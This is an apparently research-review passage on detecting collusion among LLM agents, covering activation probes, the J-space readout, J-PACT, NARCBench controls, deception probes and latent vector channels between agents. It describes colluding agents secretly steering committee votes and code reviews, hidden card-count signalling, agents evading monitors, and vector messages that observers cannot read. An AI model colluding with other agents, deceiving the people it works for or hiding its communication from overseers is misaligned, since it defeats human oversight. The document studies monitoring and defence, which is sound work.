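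*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) applied the readout to NARCBench with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model. It examined the ten highest-ranked tokens in each of the middle layers just before an agent began its reply. In Core, 86 of 100 colluders had at least one word for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse among these tokens, compared with 33 when the same agents had honest instructions. In 35 of 50 collusion runs, the two colluders shared such a word that neither honest agent had. In the honest runs, some pair of agents shared such a word that the others lacked in 4 of 50.

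These figures probably overstate how well the words would work on new cases. Molinari and Bettineschi chose the words from those that were unusually common in the colluders' own readouts, so some of the difference comes from that selection. The words for misrepresentation also include "wrong", "bias" and "unfair", which an honest committee member might have reason to use.

### The hidden card count

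In Stego, the counting player signals whether the count is negative, neutral or hot (favourable), and the partner bets accordingly. Molinari and Bettineschi examined the partner's readout at the end of the counter's message. It contained words associated with the correct range in 41% of negative hands, 54% of neutral hands and 62% of hot hands. When the same player had honest instructions, words for any range appeared in at most 10% of hands. The readout thus gave some information about what the partner knew but had not stated publicly.

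To test whether the partner used this information, Molinari and Bettineschi exchanged the strengths of the directions for "Negative" and "HOT" while the model processed the text. They left the last position unchanged because the model produces its answer there. They then had the model complete a private note about the count. Without the exchange, the partner read 2% of negative hands as hot. An exact exchange raised this to 30%, and a stronger version raised it to 57%. Exchanging random pairs of tokens had no such effect.

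The directions therefore influence the answer, but they may not simply store the count. If they did, the exchange should also have made the partner read hot hands as negative. After the exact exchange, it read none of them as negative and 90% as hot, up from 81%. The intervention may have partly just made the partner more likely to answer "hot".

### Comparing pairs of agents

Molinari and Bettineschi also developed J-PACT, a detector that needs no examples of collusion. It looks for words that two agents share more strongly with each other than with the rest of the group. For each agent i, it expresses the activations as a mixture of J-space directions and calculates the share z_i of each word in the mixture. For each word and each pair of agents i and j, it then calculates

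g_ij = √(z_i × z_j)

r_ij = g_ij − (average of g between a member of the pair and an outsider)

and sets r_ij to zero if it is negative.

Suppose the word "skip" has a share of 0.16 in both the coder and the reviewer and 0.01 in the lead. Then g is 0.16 for the coder and reviewer, and √(0.16 × 0.01) = 0.04 for either of them with the lead, so the coder and reviewer's contrast r is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. If "payment" has a share of 0.09 in all three agents because the whole team is working on payments, its contrast is zero. J-PACT averages the contrasts over the words that a pair shares, and over layers and rounds. The highest-scoring pair determines the run's score.

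The table shows average AUROCs for four models. For comparison, Molinari and Bettineschi included NARCBench's probes and a simple score for 18 words related to collusion, such as "secret" and "cheat".

| Detector | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARCBench probes | 0.993 | 0.729 | 0.999 |
| Collusion words | 0.745 | 0.652 | 1.000 |
| J-PACT | 0.921 | 0.519 | 0.991 |

J-PACT did well on Core and Stego but was close to chance on Transfer. It assumes that honest agents are interchangeable, so that only collusion gives two of them something in common that the others lack. This is reasonable for a committee whose members all have the same job, but in Transfer's code reviews one agent submits the code and three review it. Two honest reviewers share ideas about reviewing that the developer lacks, so a pair can score highly even when no agent is colluding. The same problem arises with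 the shop's team, whose lead, coder and reviewer all have different jobs.

J-PACT also had only one observation of each agent on Transfer, compared with three on Core and seven on Stego. On Core, its AUROC rose from 0.78 with one round to 0.92 with three. But 0.78 is far above its 0.519 on Transfer, so the shortage of observations probably explains only part of the failure. The probes depend less on this assumption because they compare each agent with colluders from the training data, although they also did much worse on Transfer than on Core.

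When J-PACT detects collusion in a group of four, it can show how the group divides into pairs but not which pair is colluding, because it subtracts the same outside average from both pairs. It found the right division in 99% of the Core runs it flagged.

Molinari and Bettineschi suggest J-PACT for incidents like the July attack, for which no labelled examples existed beforehand. The method has been tried only on groups of four, whereas the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board would make about 719,000 pairs. A false-alarm rate of 1% per pair would produce about 7,000 false alarms.

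### Signs that resemble remorse

An observer might also look for states other than goals and knowledge. Words of remorse, such as "regret", "apology" and "despair", appeared in the readouts of 51 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 100 colluders, but of only 3 of the same agents when they had honest instructions. This was the clearest difference between the colluders and their honest versions.

Molinari and Bettineschi count an agent as "holding" a concept if a word for that concept is among the ten highest-ranked tokens in any of the layers they examined. This concerns what the model is disposed to say, and they do not claim that it has feelings such as guilt. Models often begin a refusal with an apology, and the researchers took these readings just before the reply began. The colluders' guilt-related words might therefore reflect a tendency to refuse the instruction to collude, which would still be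 useful for an observer to know.

The causal test covered only the card count. To test whether remorse affects behaviour, researchers could weaken the directions for remorse words and see whether agents collude more often, refuse less often or only apologise less. They would also need to weaken random directions for comparison. So far, the readings are a possible warning sign of collusion, but they do not show that a remorse-like state caused any of the agents' behaviour.

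### What an operator needs

All these methods require access to the model while it runs. A provider that monitors its own model has this access, and so does a company that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

For those with access to a model's activations, the calculations can need little computing power. AcMAS's checks added about 0.2% to the time a model took to respond, and its corrections added about 12%, though only for flagged agents. Rose and colleagues ran two of their models on a workstation with two graphics processors and trained the probes on an ordinary processor. Collecting suitable examples may take more work, since each model needs its own probe, prototype or J-space readout.

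Agents might also change their activations if they know they are being monitored. When Rose and colleagues told agents that they were under evaluation, the average AUROC outside Core fell slightly for four of the five methods, including a drop from 0.89 to 0.83 for the asymmetry probe. This was a mild test, because the agents had no instructions to evade the probe. Xu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could shift an agent's activations gradually enough to avoid detection.

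Teams with agents from different developers present another difficulty, because the hundredth number in one model's vector has no particular relation to the hundredth number in another's, and the vectors may differ in length. In an exploratory test, Rose and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-32B, whose vectors have 5,120 numbers, and shortened them to fit GPT-OSS-120B, whose vectors have 2,880. The AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but these figures are very uncertain because only four agents showed the target behaviour in 1,152 runs.

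AcMAS avoids comparing different models' activations directly by keeping a separate prototype for each model, while J-PACT requires all the agents to run the same model. If the shop's coder and reviewer came from different developers, each developer could apply its own probe and report only how rarely an honest agent scores that high. The engineer could then combine the two results, as in the example with two scores of 1.8, without receiving either model's activations. Both developers would have to cooperate and measure how honest agents score on similar work.

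## Do activation monitors detect a decision or only an instruction?

Suppose someone sends the shop's coder and reviewer a private message asking them to get the faulty change approved. The coder agrees and the reviewer refuses. The message stays in both agents' contexts, so it can affect the activations behind everything they write afterwards. A probe might therefore give both a high score. The original tests of NARCBench's probes and of AcMAS could not show whether a probe would wrongly flag an agent that refused, because only the colluding or compromised agents had received harmful input.

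Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that refuse an instruction to collude. They conclude that activation monitors mostly detect the instruction, and that the agent's own decision contributes less to the signal.

### A committee with a secret brief

The study reuses the 50 committee cases from NARCBench's Core tier and uses Qwen3-14B for every agent. In one example, five agents discuss a case for four rounds, each writing one public message per round. They then vote between the option that the evidence supports and a target option. In the first round, no agent has any reason to collude. From the second round on, two of them have a secret brief containing a motive for preferring the target and an instruction to steer the committee toward it without anyone noticing. These two also exchange private messages before each of those rounds.

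In one run, a committee of four had to decide whether a state should repair its voting software before an election or accept the vendor's assurance that all was well. Two members had instructions to support the vendor, and they agreed in private to play down the evidence of security flaws. One then told the committee that an attack depended on conditions "not easily replicated in production environments". On its own, that statement looks like an independent technical opinion. Both colluders voted for the vendor's option, and both honest members voted for the repair.

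Other runs contain agents that resemble colluders. Some have a private brief and a private channel for an honest purpose, such as checking that the committee doesn't overlook evidence. Others openly state a preference for the target. In 300 runs, agents receive the colluders' brief plus a note saying that they have decided not to go along with it, and they refuse in the private channel. These agents are scripted refusers, because their prompt specifies the decision. In another 900 runs, the agents decide for themselves whether to go along with the brief.

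Mohsin and Rahman added these groups after a first version of the benchmark gave suspiciously good results. A probe reached an AUROC of 1.00, scored failed attempts as high as successful ones, and flagged every "colluder" that had no partner. They also built a second set of 1,476 runs in which a board reviews a code change with a hidden flaw, much as the shop's reviewer does.

### What can explain a high score?

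A model's activations depend on its weights (the numbers it learned in training), the context it has received and what it has written so far. If two groups of agents differ in several of these, a probe may use any of the differences to separate them. Mohsin and Rahman attribute a probe's score to one cause only if the groups differ in nothing but that cause and what the agents write as a result of it.

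An activation monitor could be responding to an instruction, a goal, a decision or an outcome. The instruction is the brief in the agent's context. The goal is the agent's collusive aim, whether it came from the brief or from training. The decision is the choice to act on that goal, and the outcome is the vote.

| Groups compared | How they differ | What a high score can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed colluders and honest agents | Instruction, goal, decision | Any of the three |
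| Colluders and scripted refusers | Refusal note, goal, decision | Any of the three |
| The same groups, without the brief and private messages | Public text | Only what the agents wrote |
| Agents with the same order to collude, some of which acted on it | Decision | The decision |
| Agents with a free choice, some of which joined | Decision | The decision |
| Agents with a goal from training and agents with honest training | Weights, goal, decision | The goal, the decision or another trace of training |
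| Any groups, after the vote | Outcome | The outcome |

The first row is the usual test. When every instructed agent also acts, even a perfect score can't show which of the three causes the probe detected. For the rows that isolate the decision, the researchers inferred each decision from the agent's behaviour and could not assign it at random, so agents that joined may differ in other ways from agents that refused. Mohsin and Rahman therefore rely on conclusions that several comparisons support.

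### The votes give the answer away

Collusion counts as successful if every colluder votes for the target, so a monitor that scores a discussion after the vote can detect successful collusion from the votes alone. A rule that flags any discussion with a vote for the target had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but caught nothing before it.

Language models that read the public discussion benefited in the same way. Their AUROC was 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it, when the test also included failed attempts. The problem is smaller where honest groups sometimes choose the target. In the code reviews, honest boards approved some of the changes, and the vote-based rule caught only 15% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate.

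Mohsin and Rahman write that NARCBench's Core tier has this fault. Rose and colleagues write in one appendix that they averaged activations from the three rounds of public discussion before the final recommendation, but in another that they took the activations at the recommendation itself. Either way, the test left out failed attempts.

### The same brief, with a refusal

All the remaining results come from before the vote and count every attempt. Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe by NARCBench's published method and tested how well its scores separated colluders from scripted refusers. The AUROC was 0.46, about chance. The probe did little better at separating colluders from agents that coordinated honestly in private (0.60).

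AcMAS had the same problem. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of scripted refusers and 76% of honest coordinators, but only 19% of agents in groups without any brief. Xu and colleagues had not released their code, so the test used a reconstruction of AcMAS's detection step. Differences from the original may explain some of the false alarms, but they seem unlikely to explain why it flagged refusers almost as often as colluders.

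Adding the look-alike groups to the training data as harmless examples produced a much stronger probe. This hard-negative probe caught 86% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and it separated colluders from scripted refusers perfectly. But only the refusers' prompts contain a refusal note, so the probe could separate the groups by detecting a brief without that note. Mohsin and Rahman checked for this in three ways.

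First, they removed the brief and the private messages from the context and had the model process the same public messages again. The AUROC for colluders against scripted refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell to 0.75 in the code reviews, and to 0.80 and 0.77 for two larger models on the committee task. The researchers had decided beforehand that 0.75 or less would count as a full replication, and only the code reviews met this standard. Most of the signal therefore seems to come from the brief, but how much varies between models. Removing the brief also gives the probe a kind of input that was absent from its training data, which could by itself lower the score.

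Second, they looked at colluders that had been ordered to collude but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. The probe flagged 59% of these runs, compared with 90% of runs in which the colluders acted and 5% of runs with scripted refusers. Third, they applied the probe to agents that could choose whether to join. It ranked those that joined above those that refused (0.86), but those that refused still scored an average of 2.17 standard deviations above a normal message.

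Distinguishing colluders from ordinary honest agents is also too easy a test. A classifier separated colluders from agents in honest groups with an AUROC of 0.88 using only the number and length of an agent's messages, its place in the speaking order and the size of the committee. Its AUROC was only 0.54 when the comparison was with scripted refusers.

If the shop's engineer shut down every agent that such a probe flagged, they might also shut down the reviewer that refused to collude. The flags would still be useful, because they could reveal that someone had hidden an instruction in the agents' input. The engineer would then have to find the instruction and learn how each agent responded to it.

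### How much could a reader of the public messages find?

In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman wanted to know how much of the hard-negative probe's lead over text monitors was due to this lack of evidence. They had a second model label which option each message favoured, and its labels matched the majority view of three people on 97% of a 60-message sample. They then trained a classifier on every member's position in each round. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 5% of all attempts and none of those in which the colluders kept their preference to themselves. The hard-negative probe caught 77% of these silent attempts, probably mostly because the brief affected the activations.

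Three text monitors in the same study exceeded the supposed 5% upper limit for monitors that read the public discussion. A classifier based on word counts caught 20% of attempts, a small language model trained for the task caught 18%, and a larger model that simply read the discussion caught 25%. The limit therefore applies only to evidence about which option each agent supports. The monitors caught some colluders through other features of the text, perhaps tone or hedging, and nobody knows how many attempts a better monitor could catch.

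Silent attempts also succeeded less often. About one in seven succeeded, compared with more than three in four of the others, and they made up only 19% of the 412 successful attempts. A text monitor that misses silent attempts therefore misses mostly failed ones, although an operator would still want to know which agents had tried.

### Agents that choose for themselves

To look for the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman trained a new probe on the agents with a free choice. 674 agents joined by the strictest criterion, which required both private agreement and a vote for the target. The probe learned to distinguish these agents from the 560 that refused, and it could not rely on detecting the brief because both groups had it.

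This decision probe separated joiners from refusers in new cases with an AUROC of 0.98. It also separated colluders from scripted refusers with an AUROC of 0.93, although its training data contained no refusal notes. After the researchers removed the brief and the private messages, its AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the hard-negative probe.

Once the brief and the private messages were removed, the same model was processing contexts that differed only in their public text, so anything the probe detected must have come from that text. The 0.73 therefore shows that colluding changed how the agents wrote, even if no reader would notice. It doesn't show that the activations hold information about the decision that the public messages lack.

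As a monitor, the decision probe missed most attempts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, its first version caught 19%, which rose to 45% after the researchers added more kinds of harmless examples to its training. Increasing the number of joiners from 160 to all 674 raised recall only from 10% to 14%. The probe's worst false alarms came from honest coordinators, so it may partly detect that an agent has agreed to something in private, whatever the purpose.

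### Goals trained into the model

An agent can also acquire a collusive goal in training, in which case there is no instruction to detect. Mohsin and Rahman trained one version of Qwen3-14B on the replies of colluders that had acted on the brief, with the brief removed, and another on the replies of honest coordinators. Both versions then took part in ten new committee cases with ordinary honest prompts. In a pilot, agents running the version trained on colluders' replies voted for the target 96% of the time, and agents running the other version never did.

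The hard-negative probe, trained only on agents with written instructions, distinguished the two versions with an AUROC of 0.995. The decision probe reached 0.928, and a classifier based on word counts reached 0.807, even though it was trained on these same runs. The probes' advantage was clearest in 474 messages from the colluding version, written before any colluder had publicly argued for the target. On these messages, the hard-negative probe still had an AUROC of 0.991 and the decision probe 0.891.

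By that point, the colluders had often argued for the target in private, so the decision probe may have responded to their private messages. Only 133 messages also came before any private argument. On these, the hard-negative probe remained accurate (0.970), but the decision probe fell to 0.668 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.79).

The probes did less well as alarms. With the threshold from the earlier committee runs, the hard-negative probe flagged every run with the colluding version, but also 21% of runs with the honestly trained version and 28% of runs with the original model. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusive runs.

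The test doesn't show exactly what the probes detected. The colluding version was trained on colluders' replies, so its activations might reflect the style of those replies as well as the colluders' goal. The other version controls for additional training, but not for this difference in style. Mohsin and Rahman report that, in earlier work by Boxo, Neelappa and Raval (2025), probes trained on more general examples did hardly better than chance (0.50 to 0.57) on a behaviour trained into the weights. They also cite a 2026 paper by Haralambiev, in which a model trained to believe in its harmful goal could evade probes.

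To test whether the model uses the direction that the hard-negative probe detects, the researchers erased it from colluders' activations as they wrote. Collusion then succeeded in 26% of attempts instead of 41%. Erasing a random direction had no such effect, and adding the direction to scripted refusers did not make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the direction represents an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused, though they say they did not test this interpretation directly. Even a probe that isolated an agent's decision would not show why the agent made it, since many different goals can produce the same choice.

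### An alarm during the discussion

Mohsin and Rahman also built an alarm that can go off in any round and does not need to know how many agents are colluding. One version considers every possible group of suspects C among the agents A and calculates

S(C) = (average score in C − average score outside C) / √(1/|C| + 1/|A∖C|)

where |C| is the number of suspects and |A∖C| is the number of other agents. Suppose five agents have scores of 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0. For the first two, S = 3 / √(1/2 + 1/3) ≈ 3.29. For the first agent alone, S ≈ 2.01, and for the first three, S ≈ 2.19. The method therefore names the first two.

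Using the hard-negative probe's scores, this method identified exactly the right agents before the vote. The probe mostly detects the brief, so the method was probably picking out the agents that had received it. The timing of the alarm also suggests this. A related version caught 93% of attempts during the discussion, and its alarm usually went off in the round when the brief arrived, which left the agents little time to show what they had decided.

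To set the alarm's threshold, the researchers recorded the highest score that each of m honest discussions reached, arranged these scores from lowest to highest, and took the one in position

k = ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉

where α is the desired false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 honest discussions and α = 0.01, k is 990. A new honest discussion is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and only ten of these are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 1%.

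This guarantee holds only if the new discussion resembles the old ones. It failed when the prompts had wording that was not in the probe's training data, because honest agents with a private brief scored higher than expected. When the researchers set the threshold on discussions with such wording, the false-alarm rate was 1.0% for a target of 1% and 5.6% for a target of 5%, with a recall of 86%. However, one person wrote all five wordings, and real users' prompts will vary more.

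The threshold also failed on a new kind of task. When the probe was transferred between committee votes and code reviews, in either direction, it still ranked collusive runs above harmless ones almost perfectly. But a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. An operator can correct this using only records of honest work on the new task. When the colluders knew about the monitor and were told to evade it, recall at the old threshold fell from 87% to 55%, mainly because all the agents' scores dropped. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

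### Do deception probes have the same problem?

Researchers who study single models have asked whether deception probes respond to the prompt or to the deception. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested them where the model deceived spontaneously, for example about insider trading. Mohsin and Rahman note that such probes detect lies with few false alarms but also flag honest text about deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) also trains its probes on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, but includes some pairs about non-deceptive behaviour as a control.

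A probe trained in this way learns the label "the instruction was deceptive", which may not coincide with "the model lied". *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calculates how often the two labels agree when both instructions are equally common and following the deceptive one means giving a false answer:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

d_honest is how often the model lies under the honest instruction, and d_deceptive is how often it lies under the deceptive one. If the model always obeys, the agreement is 1, and no test on these data can show which label the probe has learned. If it lies 10% of the time under the honest instruction and 60% under the deceptive one, the agreement is 0.75, and the probe's scores for a quarter of the answers should depend on which label it has learned.

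In that paper's experiments, the probes did not rank actual lies consistently. They also distinguished the two instructions when the researchers inserted responses that gave no answer and so could not be lies. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that its probes detect whether a model is working under a deceptive prompt but can't tell successful deception from failed deception. Such probes might still serve as warnings of intent. Some of the probes in the 2026 paper failed after trivial changes of style, but training on four styles helped them cope with new ones.

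A better test keeps the prompt the same and varies the behaviour, as Mohsin and Rahman did with free choice. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* trains some probes on instructed deception and others on spontaneous deception, then tests each on the other kind. *Telling FIBS* (2026) asks a model a multiple-choice question ten times without pressure and keeps the question only if the answer never changes. It then adds a hint that favours another answer and repeats this prompt up to 16 times. Some replies keep the original answer and others follow the hint, which gives honest and deceptive replies to the same prompt. A probe can't separate these by the prompt, though it might still be detecting that a reply follows the hint rather than that it is deceptive.

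### Have the criticised researchers replied?

Neither Rose and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues seem to have published a direct reply, but Rose and colleagues discuss the risk that a probe detects differences between prompts. They varied the wording and the reasons for colluding, and in the final round they gave all four agents an identical request, so that the instruction to collude appeared only in the colluders' standing instructions. They argue that the signal must therefore come from how each agent represents its role. However, those standing instructions were still in the colluders' context when the model produced the activations.

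They also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should have. This makes a general fault in the data less likely, but it can't show whether the main probe detects the instruction to collude, because no agent in either half had that instruction. The runs they discarded may have contained a better comparison. They removed 14 of the 50 collusion runs because the colluders had not clearly colluded, and they mention that an agent may ignore the instruction because it finds it morally objectionable. Any agents that did so had the instruction but chose not to follow it.

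Their tests on agents without instructions address the question more directly, but most of their methods did no better than chance in those tests. Mohsin and Rahman's own probe also scored at chance (0.50) when they applied it to published records of agents that had begun to collude without instructions. A classifier based on word counts reached 0.89 on the same records, because those agents discussed their collusion openly.

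### Controls for testing a monitor

Suppose a supplier offers the shop's engineer a collusion monitor with an AUROC of 0.99. Mohsin and Rahman provide a list of controls for such claims, which apply to monitors of text as well as of activations. For the shop's team, the engineer could ask for:

- scores from before the change goes live, for failed attempts as well as successful ones
- scores for agents that received the same secret instruction and refused it
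- scores for the same messages after the instruction has gone from the context
- a comparison of agents that had identical prompts and chose differently
- the score of a simple classifier that uses only features such as message length and speaking order
- the score of the best available reader of the public messages
- a test on agents whose goal comes from training, with no instruction anywhere
- recall at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%, with margins of error
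- a threshold that holds for unfamiliar wording and for the team's own honest work.

Showing that a monitor has a low false-alarm rate takes many honest runs. A monitor that raised no false alarms in the 36 honest runs of NARCBench's Transfer tier could still have a true rate of 8%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the supplier would need about 300 honest runs without a false alarm, or about 3,000 to be as confident that it is below 0.1%. Honest runs are the easiest kind to collect, since the shop's team produces one every time it repairs something without colluding, but the engineer has to be reasonably sure that the team didn't collude.

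## What can be understood when agents exchange vectors or invented codes instead of words?

Probes and the J-space readout examine what happens inside each model while the agents still write to one another in words. Some researchers have built systems in which agents exchange vectors instead. The shop's coder would then send the reviewer a block of numbers from its own computation, and an engineer who opened the log would find no text to read. Agents that develop their own signals during training pose an older version of this problem.

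An observer could try to learn whether a message affects its recipient, what effect it will have, and what it means. Learning one of these doesn't establish the next. Suppose an engineer discovers that a reviewing agent approves a change whenever a coding agent sends a certain vector. The engineer can now predict the vector's effect, but the vector could mean "the tests passed" or "skip the tests."

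### What passes between the models

*Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of eighteen representative works, distinguishes three main kinds of latent message. An embedding is the vector that represents a token at the model's input. A hidden state is the vector that one of the model's layers produces for a token. The system in *StateBridge* (2026), for example, sends the final-layer hidden states for the last part of the sender's message, such as its last 64 tokens.

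The third kind, the key-value cache, is the largest. As a model reads, each layer stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value. The key helps determine how much weight the token gets when the model processes later tokens, and the value is the information that gets weighted. Storing these vectors avoids recomputing them for each new token. *Agent Primitives* (2026) explains that another agent can use them because what a model writes next depends on the stored keys and values, not directly on the text that produced them.

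Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a team of agents that works almost entirely in vectors. The first agent reads the question. It then converts its last-layer vector into a suitable input and feeds that back into the model instead of choosing a word, repeating this for up to 80 steps. The next agent receives the first agent's whole cache, places it before its own and continues, and only the last agent writes text.

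Designers want agents to communicate without words because it can be faster and can preserve information that words leave out. With text, the sender has to write a message token by token, and the receiver has to process it again. Choosing a token also discards the other candidate tokens and their probabilities. Liu estimates that a token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state can hold more than 40,000. But a text message can have many tokens, and the receiver may be unable to use most of what a vector could hold.

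Zou and colleagues report that their team of agents ran about four times as fast as teams that used text and produced 71% to 84% fewer tokens. The paper's headline accuracy gain of 14.6% is measured against a single model. Compared with text-based teams, the average gain was 2.8% when the agents worked in sequence and 4.6% when specialists reported to a summariser. The text-based team was slightly more accurate in four of 18 comparisons on general tasks.

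Other papers report larger effects. Liu's survey lists an accuracy gain of up to 27% over text for one method that sends hidden states, and a speed-up of up to 24 times for the method in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025). These figures come from different models, tasks and computers, and Liu concludes that they do not show a general advantage over text.

Commercial agent products seem to make little or no use of latent messages so far. Liu lists real-world deployment as one of the field's open problems. The methods require access to the internals of both models, which customers who rent their models don't have. Most also require the agents to run the same model. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) removes the same-model requirement by training a component that converts one model's cache for use by another.

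These requirements also help an observer. An agent with ordinary tools can leave a note in a shared file, as the agents did before the attack on Hugging Face, but somebody usually has to build a latent channel for it. The operator therefore probably knows the channel exists and can record every vector sent through it.

### Signals that reveal a plan but change nothing

Before language models were common, researchers trained small neural networks to play games in which they could send each other signals with no fixed meaning. The agents began by choosing signals at random, and rewards shaped how they used them. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, asked how anyone could tell whether such agents really communicate. They separated two questions:

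- Does the message depend on what the sender observes or does? They call this positive signaling.
- Does the message change what the receiver does? They call this positive listening.

A common measure of positive signaling is the mutual information between the sender's message m and its next action a:

I = Σ p(m, a) ln [p(m, a) / (p(m) p(a))]

where the sum covers every combination of message and action. Suppose the shop's coder can send only "red" or "blue". In 100 rounds it sends each signal 50 times. It changes the program after 40 of the red signals and after 10 of the blue ones, and otherwise waits. Then

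I = 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.25) ≈ 0.19 nats

The value of I would be 0.69 if the signal always revealed the action, and 0 if the two were unrelated. The calculation does not include the reviewer, so even the highest score would not show that the reviewer attends to the signals.

To test for positive listening, the engineer can restart the reviewer from the same point several times, delivering red in some runs and blue in others. Suppose the reviewer approves the change in 90% of runs after red and 20% after blue. If both signals are equally common, the mutual information between the signal and the reviewer's action is about 0.28 nats. The mutual information would be zero if the reviewer approved equally often after either signal. Lowe and colleagues average this quantity over many situations and call the result the causal influence of communication.

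Counting how often signals and responses occur together can mislead in two ways. The coder and the reviewer may both react to the same test log, so that the coder's signal matches the reviewer's action even though the reviewer ignores the signal. Or the reviewer may respond to red by approving small changes and rejecting large ones, so that the two effects cancel out in the average. The causal test avoids both errors because it changes only the signal and examines each situation separately.

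Lowe and colleagues found agents that sent signals related to their own actions but mostly ignored the signals they received. In their games, a table gave each agent's reward for every combination of actions, and the tables changed every round. Both agents saw the tables, exchanged signals, then acted at the same time. In games with two actions, the mutual information between an agent's signal and its own action averaged 0.20, yet in 89% of those games, changing the signal had almost no effect on the other agent. With eight actions, this was true of 99.9% of games.

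In another run, the researchers replaced every signal with a random one before the other agent saw it. The original signals could no longer influence the other agent, but they still predicted the sender's actions just as well (0.20). This happened because one network chose both the signal and the action, so the features it had learned for choosing actions also affected its signals. With separate networks for signals and actions, the measure of how well signals predicted actions fell to 0.03.

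An observer could still use such signals to predict what the sender will do, but they would not be evidence of coordination, however consistently the sender used them.

### Replacing one latent message with another

When language models exchange vectors, removing a message is a poor test of whether its content matters, because the receiver may fail simply because an empty input is unfamiliar. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) therefore also tests the receiver with a message that the sender produced for a different problem. The total effect of a message on accuracy is then the effect of receiving one about another problem instead of none, plus the additional effect of receiving the right one.

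They ran the test with two sizes of the Qwen3 model, on the kind of channel Zou and colleagues had built. The table shows percentage-point changes in accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Model and problems | Effect of a message about another problem | Additional effect of the right message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −6.17 | +5.17 | −1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +3.96 | −2.29 | +1.67 |
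| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +8.33 | +6.67 | +15.00 |

In the first row, the message's content helped but the mere presence of a message did harm, so an observer who saw only the total might conclude that the channel does almost nothing. In the last row, more than half of the gain remained when the message concerned the wrong problem. The GSM8K results come from only 100 problems for the smaller model and 60 for the larger one, so the exact figures are uncertain. Zhang and Emu also had the receiver produce a message for itself with the same amount of computation, because even useful content may not require a second agent.

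*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) predicted the effect of agents' messages as well as detecting it. The agents ran on diffusion models, which write an answer by repeatedly revising a partly blank text. In one task, the first agent knew which of ten codes it needed, and the second had the list of codes. They communicated through messages of four vectors with 128 numbers each. The first agent always gave the right code with these messages, but only 10% of the time without them. When the researchers changed the code in the second agent's list, the first agent gave the new code every time.

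The researchers also tested the agents on science questions that required two facts, and gave each agent one fact. The receiving agent answered 73% correctly without messages and 81% with them. With messages from a different question, it answered only 47% correctly, so it was using the messages' content.

These predictions did not require translating the vectors. But Gazzaev and colleagues had trained the channel separately for each task, so they knew what the messages were about and which fact to change. An observer who found an unfamiliar channel would first have to discover both.

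### Translating a code by the beliefs it produces

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) tried to recover the meaning of "neuralese", their name for the vectors that trained agents exchange. They had no bilingual texts from which to learn a translation, so they treated a vector and an English phrase as having the same meaning if both led a listener to the same belief about the speaker's situation.

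By Bayes' rule, the belief that situation x holds after message z is

β(x) = p(z | x) p(x) / Σ p(z | x′) p(x′)

where the sum covers all possible situations x′. Suppose the coder sends red in 90% of cases when the tests fail and in 10% of cases when they pass, and both are equally common. A listener who receives red should believe with a probability of 0.9 that the tests fail. Judging by how people have used two English phrases, "the tests are failing" would raise this probability to 0.95 and "the tests look odd" to 0.6. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the beliefs is 0.02 for the first phrase and 0.23 for the second, so the better translation of red is "the tests are failing". The full method averages the divergence over what the listener might already know.

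Andreas and colleagues considered choosing translations that lead the listener to the same action rather than the same belief, and gave an example in which this produces a false translation. One language has a word for each of three shapes, while the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull one lever if the shape is large and another if it is small. The natural translation of "hexagon" is "many", but here only "few" makes the listener pull the right lever.

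They also proved that preserving beliefs limits the loss in performance. If the divergence is at most D and rewards range from 0 to 1, a listener who chooses the best action given its belief loses at most √(2D) on average. With D = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2. The proof covers a simplified game with one message and one action.

The method did well when a speaker only had to identify a colour, but much worse in a driving game in which two cars had to cross an intersection without seeing each other. In the test, a listener had to choose which of two situations a message came from. Trained agents chose correctly 85% of the time with the original vectors. A simulated human listener was right 57% of the time with the English translations, compared with 50% for randomly chosen translations and 77% for messages written by people. Most of what the vectors conveyed was therefore lost, although some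 of the loss may be due to the simulated listener, which agreed with real people only 77% of the time.

The method needs a list of possible situations and phrases people have used in them. A driving game can supply both, but nobody can list every situation a coding agent might describe. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) lists newer ways to turn a model's internal vectors into text. Some match a vector with words in the model's vocabulary, as the J-space readout does, and others train a second model to describe it freely. Zou and colleagues also provide a debugging mode that converts their agents' vectors into readable text.

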